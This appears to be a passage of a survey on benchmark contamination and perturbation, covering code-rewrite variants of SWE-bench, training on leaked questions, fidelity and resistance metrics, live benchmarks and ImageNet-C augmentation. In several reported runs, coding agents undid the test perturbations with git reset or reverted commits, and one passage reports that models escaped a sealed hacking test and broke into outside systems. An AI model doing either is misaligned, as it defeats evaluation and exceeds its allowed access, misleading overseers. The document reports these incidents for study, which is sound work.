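Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic avoid the doubt about whether a paraphrase has kept a question's meaning. But someone must write each template, and many questions, such as when a temple was built, have no formula to put new numbers into. *Revive Legacy Scientific Reasoning Benchmark by Growing Perturbation* proposes comparing number changes with new story settings and misleading additions on a shared collection of older tests, but has no results yet.

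Some tests give a model an object to work on. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), the objects are other neural networks, and language models must read, repair or write their weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. Because a model might remember from its training where a fault lies in a well-known public network, *WeightBench* regenerates the networks with fresh random seeds and shuffles their internal parts in ways that leave their behaviour the same.

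The simplest shuffle reorders the neurons. A layer with two neurons might compute v₁f(w₁x) + v₂f(w₂x), where x is the input, w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights, f is a fixed function and v₁ and v₂ are the outgoing weights. If the two neurons swap places along with their weights, the sum is the same. A layer of 64 neurons has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹, so knowing where something is in one copy doesn't help find it in another. The researchers also use rotations where two layers meet without a function like f between them. If W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices and R is a rotation matrix, then (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂W₁, because RᵀR is the identity matrix.

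This family gives the strongest guarantee that the original and the variant are equivalent. A model can still carry over a general method for finding faults, but that is the skill the test is meant to measure. The published results do not show how much the shuffling matters, because every run used the same seed. Measuring its effect would require comparing a model's scores on networks it had trained on with its scores on fresh copies.

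### Fourteen ways to rewrite a program

Code variants fall between paraphrases and shuffled networks in how certain we can be that they are equivalent to the original, because tests can check that a rewritten program behaves as before but cannot prove it. Mahmud and colleagues give the most complete account of how to make code variants. Their sampler combines three of 14 changes in each variant. The first nine changes in the table rewrite existing code, and the other five insert code that has no effect.

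| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch branches | `if x: A else: B` becomes `if not x: B else: A` |
| Split a condition | `if a and b` becomes `if a` with `if b` inside it |
| Swap a comparison | `a < b` becomes `b > a` |
| Negate twice | `if x` becomes `if not not (x)` |
| Reorder a sum or product | `a + b` becomes `b + a` |
| Rename a local variable | `result` becomes `outcome` |
| Split a string | `"timeout"` becomes `"time" + "out"` |
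| Rewrite a `for` loop | The code fetches each item explicitly until none is left |
| Unroll a `while` loop | One round of the loop appears separately before the rest |
| Add a true condition | A block sits inside an `if` whose condition always holds |
| Add error handling | A block catches errors and passes them on unchanged |
| Add a dead block | The program gains a few lines that never run |
| Add a dead string | An unused variable holds a phrase from the problem description |
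| Add a dead method | A class gains a method that does nothing, named after one in the problem description |

The sampler makes a change only where it can establish that the change is safe. For example, `a + b` and `b + a` are equal for numbers but not for text, where `+` joins two strings in order. The sampler therefore swaps `a` and `b` only if it can work out that both are numbers. Adding a method to a class is usually harmless, but it can affect classes that inspect their own contents, so the sampler skips those.

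The researchers checked the changes by applying them one at a time, at every eligible place, to three projects with large test suites: SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray. All 42,971 tests gave the same results as before under each of the 14 changes. The researchers did not rerun the test suites on each variant, because if every change preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them. The check could still miss errors in code the tests do not cover. Some of the evaluation tasks also came from other projects, where an occasional faulty rewrite would look like a failure by the agent.

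### The random choices and the untouched tests

How much a variant differs from the original depends on which changes, files and sites the sampler randomly picks. In a typical task, the changes affected about 7–8% of the lines of code and also inserted new lines. The sampler always includes the files that need the fix. Otherwise, many variants would differ only in code that the agent never needs to read.

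A fourth random choice is which keywords to use in the two changes that add decoys, the dead string and the dead method. A language model reads the problem description and lists the method names and phrases in it. The sampler draws a few of these for each decoy change and limits how many files receive them. An agent that searches the project for a phrase from the description then finds decoys among the matches and has to work out which matches are relevant.

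The sampler doesn't change the project's test files, because they are used to score the agent. Each task has some tests that fail until the fault is fixed and others that already pass and must keep passing. If the sampler rewrote them, a lower score might come from a damaged test rather than the agent. Tests also call functions by name, so renaming public functions would make correct fixes fail. The sampler therefore renames only variables inside a single function.

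### Twenty runs against twenty variants

Mahmud and colleagues took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 repair tasks. They chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, which leaves more room for scores to fall than to rise. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B in two scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files). The mini-SWE-agent scaffold offers only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching and editing and can hand parts of a job to helper agents. This gave 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

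Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants, for 17,280 runs in all. Repeated runs on the original are needed because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. An agent that fixes a fault in 17 of 20 attempts fails 15% of the time without any perturbation, so one success on the original and one failure on a variant would not show that the variant caused the failure. With 20 runs on each side, the success rate on a single task has to change by about 25 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Only 14 of 432 comparisons for individual tasks met that threshold, so the main conclusions rest on averages over many tasks.

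The researchers also show that 20 variants run once each are better than, say, four variants run five times each. Let R be the total number of runs on variants and K the number of runs per variant. Let σ² measure how much the chance of success differs from one variant to another, and ν the average randomness of the agent on any one variant. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

(Kσ² + ν) / R.

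For a fixed total number of runs R, raising the number of runs per variant, K, makes the estimate less precise whenever variants differ in difficulty, because repeated runs on the same variant sample only the agent's randomness and not the differences between variants. For example, with invented values of σ² = 0.04, ν = 0.12 and R = 20, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points with one run per variant and 12.6 with five.

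### Small falls and higher costs

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations. Six of the falls were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The significant results would probably recur if the researchers ran the same tasks again, but they might not hold for the rest of either benchmark.

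No model was the most robust throughout. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) but the most in OpenCode (5.5 points). The "jagged frontier" in the paper's title refers to this pattern. The ranking of models by success rate hardly changed, as in the paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues. The only change was on SWE-bench Pro, where two models that were 0.2 points apart on the original code swapped places.

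The perturbations raised costs more consistently than they lowered scores. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0–22.9% more on the variants in all eight combinations. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, so each step also cost more, mostly because the agents read more text. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8–12.6% in OpenCode but barely changed in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who records only whether the agent succeeded would miss these increases.

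### Agents that undid the changes

In early trials, agents often noticed when a variant contained many decoys and restored the original code with a command such as `git reset`. These runs then measured performance on the original task instead of the variant. The sampler therefore limits the number of keywords and the number of files that receive them.

The limits did not stop it entirely. In one later run, MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest entry had introduced the strange code, and reversed that entry before fixing the fault. An evaluator could make this harder by hiding the changes from the project's history. Such reversals probably make the measured falls smaller.

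Other agents were misled. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a phrase from a problem description and was sidetracked by dead strings containing it. Kimi saw a test fail, blamed an unrelated split string, and submitted a wrong fix. In another run, Opus fixed the fault but also spent effort simplifying the altered code. These examples come from 20 runs that the researchers picked for close reading, mostly because something unusual had happened, so they do not show how common each behaviour is.

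### Random changes and targeted changes

Random sampling gives only a lower bound on the damage that a family of changes can do, because it ignores whether the agent failed and so cannot search for the most damaging variants. Suppose that an agent always succeeds on 19 variants and always fails on the twentieth. Its success rate falls by 5 percentage points on average, but by 100 on the twentieth variant alone. The average is more useful for estimating how an agent copes with ordinary differences between codebases, while the worst case matters more when deliberate attacks are a concern.

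Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, chose changes specifically to make tasks harder. They had noticed that agents often solve SWE-bench Verified tasks after reading very little of the code. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. The researchers therefore removed the clues that make this possible, without changing how the programs behaved. They sent each import (a line that loads code from another file) through a chain of four intermediate files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put similar-looking fakes nearby, and moved fixed values out of the code into separate data files.

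The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and every model did worse. Agents opened an average of 13.2 files, up from 4.8. They worked in mini-SWE-agent, the same scaffold in which Mahmud and colleagues' random changes lowered scores on the same benchmark by an average of 1.3 points. The models and task selection differed, so the comparison is rough, but a fall of 17 points is clearly much larger.

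The larger fall is not evidence of more memorisation, because a program that behaves the same can still be harder to repair, and an agent that had never seen the original would also have to follow the longer import chains. The researchers also turned the obstacles into separate tasks, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain. GPT-5 succeeded on these 11% of the time, and 82% of the time when given a summary of how the files fitted together. It could evidently do the repair but had trouble working out the project's structure, which is a real weakness but a different one from overfitting.

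The small falls in score under random changes are no better as a measure of memorisation. Mahmud and colleagues altered the code but not the problem descriptions, so a model that remembers fixes, as some did in OpenAI's probe, could still recall the right one and adapt it to the altered files. Its score would then overstate its ability and hardly fall. The falls were also larger on SWE-bench Pro than on the older SWE-bench Verified, at 1.9 points against 1.3 in mini-SWE-agent and 3.7 against 1.9 in OpenCode. If the falls came mainly from models losing the use of memorised fixes, they would probably be larger on Verified, since the fixes that models could recite came from there.

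## The case for new questions instead of altered ones

Because of carry-over, some researchers think evaluators should write new questions instead of altering old ones. An altered question keeps parts of the original, such as the facts it asks about, the steps of its solution and often the answer. If a model stores these by meaning instead of by exact wording, rewording the question lowers its score very little. Researchers have tested this by deliberately leaking a test to a model and measuring how much the leak helps on other versions of the questions.

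### Training on reworded test questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a strong language model to reword the questions in three tests. A program checked each new version for a run of words shared with the original, which is how developers usually search their training data for leaked questions. If it found one, the language model tried again. The reworded version of one GSM8K question, about a woman who sells her ducks' leftover eggs, changed most of the phrasing but kept every number, so the answer stayed the same.

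The researchers then trained small open models from Meta on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. They used Llama 2 for GSM8K and MMLU, and a version of it specialised for code on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Test | Size of model (parameters) | Score before | Score after training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | 13 billion | 28.7 | 95.3 |
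| MMLU | 7 billion | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | 7 billion | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | 13 billion | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. If the larger model memorised no exact copies, its gains correspond to a carry-over of about 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.69 on MMLU in the expected-score formula.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the models were trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, far more exposure than a stray copy on the web would give. The untrained models were also given five worked examples before each test question, while the trained ones were given none. This probably makes the gains look smaller than they were, since worked examples usually help.

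The gains were smaller when the leaked version differed more from the test. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on a Chinese translation of MMLU's questions and options scored 80.9 on the English original. Translation into another programming language reduced the carry-over more. Training on C versions of HumanEval's Python tasks raised the larger code model's score only from 36.0 to 48.2, a carry-over of about 0.19.

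Reworded copies also turn up in ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues searched parts of two public training sets, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, and found close matches for 8–18% of the HumanEval tasks. They found matches for 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5. Filtering only for shared strings would miss many of these. The researchers therefore called for "fresh, one-time exams" like the programming contests on Codeforces and the data science competitions on Kaggle.

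### A controlled test of 20 alterations

Yang and colleagues leaked the variants and tested on the originals. An evaluator who alters a leaked test faces the opposite situation, in which the model has seen the originals and is tested on the variants. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation for 20 ways of altering a question.

They began with 14 open models and dropped every model that any of three contamination detectors flagged. One detector hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to reproduce it, which a model that has never seen the question should rarely be able to do. Ten models remained, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The tests were ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, whose questions are about invented people and places. RepliQA came out in December 2024, so none of the models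 could have trained on it.

The researchers then contaminated each model by training it on the original test. For the mild dose, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 unrelated examples to imitate accidental contamination. For the heavy dose, they trained on the test questions alone, three times over, to imitate a developer who cheats. The effect varied widely between models. Under the heavy dose, Vicuna 7B gained 54.7 points on GSM8K, while Falcon3 10B gained 3.3.

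Sun and colleagues object to the usual way of judging an alteration, which is to check whether a contaminated model scores lower on the variants. Suppose the contaminated model scores 95% on the originals and 70% on the variants. If the clean model scored 70%, the alteration has removed all the benefit of the leak. If the clean model scored 50%, more than 40% of the benefit remains. Comparing averages can also mislead, because two models with the same average may have solved different questions.

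They therefore compare answers question by question. Let M be the clean model, M⁺ the same model after contamination, D the original test and D′ the altered one. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and H is the share of places in which two such lists differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M⁺, D′)).

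An invented test with five questions illustrates both measures.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, variants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Contaminated model, variants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The clean model's results on the originals and the variants differ only in Q2, so fidelity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. On the variants, the clean and contaminated models differ in Q2 and Q3, so resistance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The contaminated model was not trained on the variants, but it scores three times as high on them as the clean model.

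An unaltered test has perfect fidelity by definition, and a test on an unrelated subject would have high resistance but poor fidelity. An alteration is therefore useful only if it does well on both measures. The table gives the averages for MMLU.

| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance, mild dose | Resistance, heavy dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
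| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Even the unaltered test has a resistance of 0.85, because contamination mostly turns wrong answers into right ones, and a model that already gets most questions right has few answers left to change. A better guide is how much of the remaining change an alteration prevents. Under the heavy dose, 14.8% of results changed on the unaltered MMLU. The figure fell to 14.1% with synonyms, 11.1% with the six combined changes, and 3.6% with questions requiring analysis, which GPT-4 wrote from the old ones.

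The pattern was similar elsewhere. On GSM8K, the best method raised resistance under the heavy dose from 0.737 to 0.771, but fidelity fell to 0.811. None of the 16 alterations meant to preserve a question's meaning did significantly better than no alteration on all five tests, though some combined ones did on a few. Translation into Chinese gave the most uneven result, raising resistance under the heavy dose from 0.597 to 0.959 on RepliQA but only from 0.852 to 0.855 on MMLU.

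The four methods in which GPT-4 wrote a new question from the old one all had significantly higher resistance than the unaltered test on the two tests where the researchers tried them, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. For comparison, a model that scores 70% on each of two unrelated tests would get matching results on 58% of the pairs by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). One ARC-Challenge question asked for the products of hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. Its replacement asked how that reaction compares with other neutralisation reactions, a harder question. Even alterations meant to keep the meaning could change the correct answer. TruthfulQA asks at what age one can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. The six combined changes moved the question to the United States, which made that answer wrong.

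Sun and colleagues note that a question with low fidelity can still be good. But somebody has to check the new version by hand, so the evaluator loses much of the saving that made alteration attractive.

The study has important limits. The models were small and were trained on the test just before being tested on it, whereas a large model's training data may include the test only once among trillions of words. The resistance measure also counts any change in the results as a failure. A weak model that trains on 1,319 arithmetic problems probably gets better at arithmetic, so some of its extra right answers on the variants may come from that improvement instead of memory. Training a second copy of each model on similar questions from outside the test would have separated the two effects.

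### Newly generated questions after a leak

An experiment with follow-up questions gives stronger support for using new questions. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated interviewer, built on GPT-4.1, that asks a model questions from an existing test and then writes new ones on related matters. It picks out the people, diseases or other things mentioned in the old questions and looks them up in a network that links things appearing in the same reference text. It then follows a few links and writes a question from the passages it has collected, so the follow-ups draw on facts beyond those in the original question.

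The researchers trained three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the questions from two tests. MedQA contains questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and MultiHop-RAG contains questions that combine facts from several news articles. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the leaked questions and on the first round of follow-ups.

| Model | MedQA, leaked | MedQA, new | MultiHop-RAG, leaked | MultiHop-RAG, new |
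|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +20.3 | −4.4 | +39.7 | +1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | +4.8 | −6.2 | +32.7 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +8.3 | 0.0 | +42.6 | +6.0 |

Leaking the test raised scores on it by up to 43 points but barely changed scores on the new questions. The later rounds gave similar results.

However, the interviewer normally adapts its questions to the model, which could hide some carry-over. On a test without difficulty labels, a right answer earns 1.5 points and a wrong one earns none. The average over three questions sets the difficulty of the next question, which is easy up to 0.5, medium up to 1 and hard above that. A clean model that gets one of the three right averages 0.5 and receives an easy question, while a model that has memorised all three averages 1.5 and receives a hard one. If the interviewer adapted this way during the contamination experiment, the contaminated models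 would have received harder follow-up questions because they had memorised the test, and this would have held their scores down.

Shi and colleagues did not measure fidelity either. Before any leak, Llama 3 scored 48.8% on the MultiHop-RAG questions and 28.3% on the first follow-ups, so the new questions were not equivalent to the old ones.

### Five kinds of contamination and their remedies

New questions do not close every route by which answers reach a model. Angulo and colleagues describe five routes, each with the remedy that closes it, and order them so that the usual remedy for one does not close the next.

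| Kind | What reaches the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keep the question out of training data |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Control the sources, or ask questions that combine several |
| Temporal | News of the event that settled the question | Ask about matters unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that many similar questions share | Perturb the questions, or generate them anew |
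| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the system and review what it did |

A private medical test can have derivative contamination if its questions are based on published case reports, because a model may have read the reports without seeing the test. Temporal contamination can affect even a new question. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to use old evidence to predict which gene causes a disease, when the model's training data already includes the gene's discovery.

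The scheme explains why rewording fails against leaked questions. Angulo and colleagues class a reworded leak as direct contamination, because keeping the test private would have prevented it. They see perturbation as the answer to a different problem, in which a new question follows an old template. A newly written problem about a shopkeeper's takings may need the same three steps as thousands of problems in the training data, and a model may reproduce the steps without following the text. Perturbing the problem can reveal this, unlike writing another problem of the same kind.

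New questions are no better than altered ones at preventing models from finding answers during the test, because the correct answer has to be stored somewhere for marking. For example, a coding agent may find the real fix in the project's later history. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their sealed environment and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them access to an answer key, but the incident showed that isolation can fail.

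The researchers argue for the scheme from definitions and have not yet tested it on a broad set of documented cases. They have had two outsiders apply it to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 8% fully reported a control for distributional contamination, and none covered all five kinds. The two readers often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

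### Tests with a supply of new questions

Several evaluators now renew their questions on a schedule. LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and datasets. It had 1,000 questions after its first update. The organisers plan to replace a sixth of them every month, starting with the oldest and easiest, so the whole test turns over in about six months. They withhold each new batch for a month, which protects those questions as a private seed protects the variants in a perturbation schedule.

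The benefit depends on how much time passes between the end of a model's training data and the test. Suppose that the organisers keep six batches of questions in use and replace the oldest every month. If the training data end three months before the test, only two of the six batches were public by then, so at most a third of the questions can have leaked directly. If the data end six months before the test, none of them can have leaked this way.

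Keeping to such a plan is hard. The 2024 paper describes only two completed updates, although its results include models from late November of that year, five months after the first version came out. The second update replaced 132 questions, a little less than a sixth. *Position* (2026) still gives the rate as about a sixth a month, and it collected LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 sets of questions.

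*LiveMathematicianBench* (last updated March 2026) applies the same idea to research mathematics. Each month, its organisers write multiple-choice questions based on newly posted papers, and they publish models' accuracy by month. Readers can then check whether a model does worse on papers posted after its training data ended, although a drop may also occur because some months' questions are harder.

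*Uncheatable Eval* uses newly published text instead of written questions, and measures how well a model predicts each next word or part of a word. The better the predictions, the fewer bits the text could be stored in, so the score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A 1,000-byte article (8,000 bits) that needs 480 bits scores 6%, and lower is better. The July 2026 round tested 80 models on 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Gemma 4 31B had the best score, 6.00%, among the 25 models in the main results.

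This kind of test takes little work to renew because the text itself supplies the answers, but it suits only models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its developers also point out that recently published text may still contain material from a model's training data, since new articles may quote old ones and programmers copy code.

Opponents can also make a test new each time it is run. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) has seven models play an elimination game based on the television programme *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, the players talk in private, argue their case to the group and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. The models have no answer to memorise, since each game depends on what the other players do. Each model has an estimated skill, and its chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of everyone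 in the game. After 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had a skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 had 3.10, so GPT-5.5 would win about 64% of contests between the two.

Such a test can always distinguish a better player from the current leader, but it measures persuasion and alliance-building, which are of little use to someone choosing a model for accounting. The ratings also depend on which other models are playing. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer than models from other developers were. Murphy published the game logs, so future models could train on them and learn how earlier models played, which might help them in the game without making them more persuasive in general.

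### What new questions cost

Good questions are expensive when experts write them. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 questions of GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Humanity's Last Exam, a later collection of very hard academic questions, had a budget of $500,000 for its questions. At such prices, replacing a sixth of a test's questions every month would soon exhaust its budget.

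Automatic generation has made new questions much cheaper to produce. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) produced 1,854 multiple-choice questions from five textbooks on machine learning and finance for $515, or 28 cents each. Gemini 3.1 Pro first laid out the steps of a solution and then wrote a question to fit them. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

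Checking the questions takes additional time. Experts spent 118 hours checking 290 of them, about 24 minutes each, and at that rate the full set would take more than 700 hours. In the random part of their sample, the answer key was wrong for 3 of 202 questions, or about 1.5%. Islam and colleagues cite higher error rates for older tests, 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU.

The researchers also hid a wrong option in each of a set of questions, as Sun and colleagues had, and asked three leading models to reproduce it. The models succeeded much less often on the new questions than on three existing tests. This is good evidence against direct contamination, but it does not rule out derivative contamination, since the textbooks themselves may be in the training data. Using models as authors raises a further difficulty, because a model may find questions it wrote or approved easier than other models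 do, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the 12 models that then took the test.

The second drawback is that scores from different editions are hard to compare, which Murphy gives as a reason for using a game instead. If one model scores 60% on the spring edition and another scores 66% on the autumn edition, the second model may be better or the autumn questions may be easier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, notes on its *LiveBench* page that each release fixes its questions and scoring rules, so models can be compared like for like within a release.

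Comparing models across releases requires retesting the old ones. White and colleagues plan for this by keeping only 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and testing them on about 200 new questions a month. That is a modest load for short questions, but it would be much heavier for coding tasks that take an agent hours. Retesting also becomes impossible once a developer withdraws an old model.

Evaluators could compare editions through the questions they share. Neighbouring editions of LiveBench should have about five-sixths of their questions in common, but these are the older ones, which have had the most time to leak. The new sixth is less likely to have leaked, but scores on it are much noisier. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 3.8 on 167, so a monthly batch alone cannot separate models a few points apart.

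### How defenders of perturbation can answer

The experiments with deliberate leaks are strong evidence against light rewording, but much weaker evidence about changes that alter the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues put new numbers into templates for GSM8K, and none of the 20 methods that Sun and colleagues tried does this. New numbers make a memorised answer useless. A model may still remember the method, but applying a method to new numbers is a large part of what a school mathematics test measures. The closest methods in Sun and colleagues' study wrote new questions with new answers, and those had the highest resistance. The results therefore fit the view that carry-over is high while the answer stays the same and drops when it changes, though a direct test with templates would be more convincing.

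Defenders of altered questions can also point out that the evaluator can compare a model's results on each variant and its original, using the original as a control. A replacement question has no such pair, so a lower score on a new edition may only mean that the new questions are harder. Pairing is an advantage only if the variant is about as hard as its original, and the low fidelity of the combined alterations suggests that it may not be.

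The evidence also doesn't require discarding old tests. Sun and colleagues consider MMLU and GSM8K good tests worth keeping, and they call for better ways of altering them. In some fields there may be no real alternative to altering existing tests. A new question about a rare disease has to rest on published cases, so it can suffer from derivative contamination from the day it appears.

The two approaches already overlap in LiveBench, where many of the tasks come from programs that make random choices. One program assembles harder mathematics problems from random components, and another generates logic puzzles about which person has which hobby. These tasks need no new source material, because knowing earlier problems does not give a model the answer to the next one. Another task gives the model the abstract of a scientific paper with random misspellings and asks for a corrected copy. A model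 that had memorised the abstract could recite the clean text even if the misspellings were new, so the organisers take the abstracts from recent papers.

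## The case against trusting robustness to a published list of perturbations

LiveBench's misspelling task uses recent abstracts so that a model cannot recite the clean text from memory. But a developer could still train a model on millions of misspelled sentences without seeing the test. That model would do well on every fresh draw of misspellings, but its score would not measure how well it handles a badly scanned page. Some researchers therefore distrust any claim of robustness that rests on a published list of perturbations, even when no model has memorised any test items.

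### How a fair score can support a false claim

As with the bakery template, a developer who knows the perturbation family can train a model on samples from it, which raises the score even on variants that were not in the training data. Keeping the seed secret does not prevent this, because the developer does not need to know the exact variants.

Nobody has cheated at this point, and the model has acquired a real skill. But the test measured robustness to only one family of perturbations, so it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of robustness in general. A higher score is evidence of wider robustness only if learning to handle one kind of change also helps with other kinds.

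Training on the published perturbations is harmless if they cover the conditions of use. Suppose a bank wants software to transcribe its phone calls and tests it on recordings with random line noise, mixed in the proportions that occur on its own lines. A developer who trains on the same mixture has done what the bank hoped for. Sticky actions are likewise harmless if the evaluator only wants to know whether an agent responds to the screen. But suppose a carmaker reads that the software is "robust to noise" and installs it in cars. The test never included open windows or talking passengers, so the score is misleading for that use.

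*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says evaluators should state what a test changes, by how much, and what the training covered, and should match any claim about generalisation to the changes tested. One of its examples is VIMA-Bench, a set of robot tasks with four declared levels. The first level puts familiar objects in new places, the second combines them in new ways, the third uses unseen objects and textures, and the fourth uses four of the 17 tasks, which are held out of training. A robot that passes just the first level has shown only that it can cope with new placements.

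How much damage a known family of perturbations does therefore depends on how far training on one kind of perturbation carries over to others. The study that framed this debate measured that transfer in image recognition.

### ImageNet-C and its lookalikes

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They corrupted the images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and changes of contrast, each at five severities. Models were meant to be trained only on clean photographs and then tested on the corrupted ones. Because the list is public, a developer could train on the same 15 corruptions. Researchers normally avoided this, but they did train on photographs altered in other random ways, a technique called data augmentation, and errors on ImageNet-C fell sharply.

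Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that leaving the exact test corruptions out of training was not enough. They started with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained each model on pictures made by overlaying several randomly altered copies of the original, using only one type of alteration per model. They then tested all the models on motion blur, which none had trained on. Models trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better than a model trained on clean pictures, while models trained with colour changes did no better. The geometric changes probably helped because several shifted copies of a picture look blurred when overlaid.

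To test this idea more widely, they needed to measure how alike two types of change are. They took a network trained on ordinary pictures and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, f̂(x), as a description of picture x. They then described a change t by how far it moves these numbers on average:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

Two changes count as similar if they move the description in a similar way, even if they alter different pixels.

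The natural next step would be to compare the average training change with the average corruption, but this predicts errors badly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered stray pixels) and gradually reduced the share of noise. The distance between the averages grew steadily, yet errors on noisy pictures stayed low until the share of noise was almost zero. A network can evidently learn a great deal from rare examples. They therefore used the minimal sample distance, which looks only at the closest training change:

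d = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖ over all sampled training changes a,

where c runs over samples of the corruption. For an invented example with only two numbers per description, let the corruption average (4, 0) and let the training changes be (0, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 1). The average training change is (1.33, 2.33), which is 3.5 away from the corruption. The minimal sample distance is 1, because the third change is that close.

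The researchers took nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a network on each of their 512 possible subsets. They then measured each network's errors on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture counterpart of ImageNet-C. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between the minimal sample distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks trained on something closer to the corruption usually made fewer mistakes. Adding shifts to the training mixture brought it closer to motion blur but not to unrelated corruptions. The measure failed for brightness, perhaps because ordinary pictures already vary so much in brightness.

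### An equally hard set that looks different

If lookalikes explain the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. They selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C by their own measure and named the set ImageNet-C-bar.

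They also adjusted the severities so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. Without this step, a higher error rate might only have meant that the new corruptions were harder. They fixed the selection before looking at the results of any augmentation method.

The table gives the error rates, in per cent, and each method's improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points.

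| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
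| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

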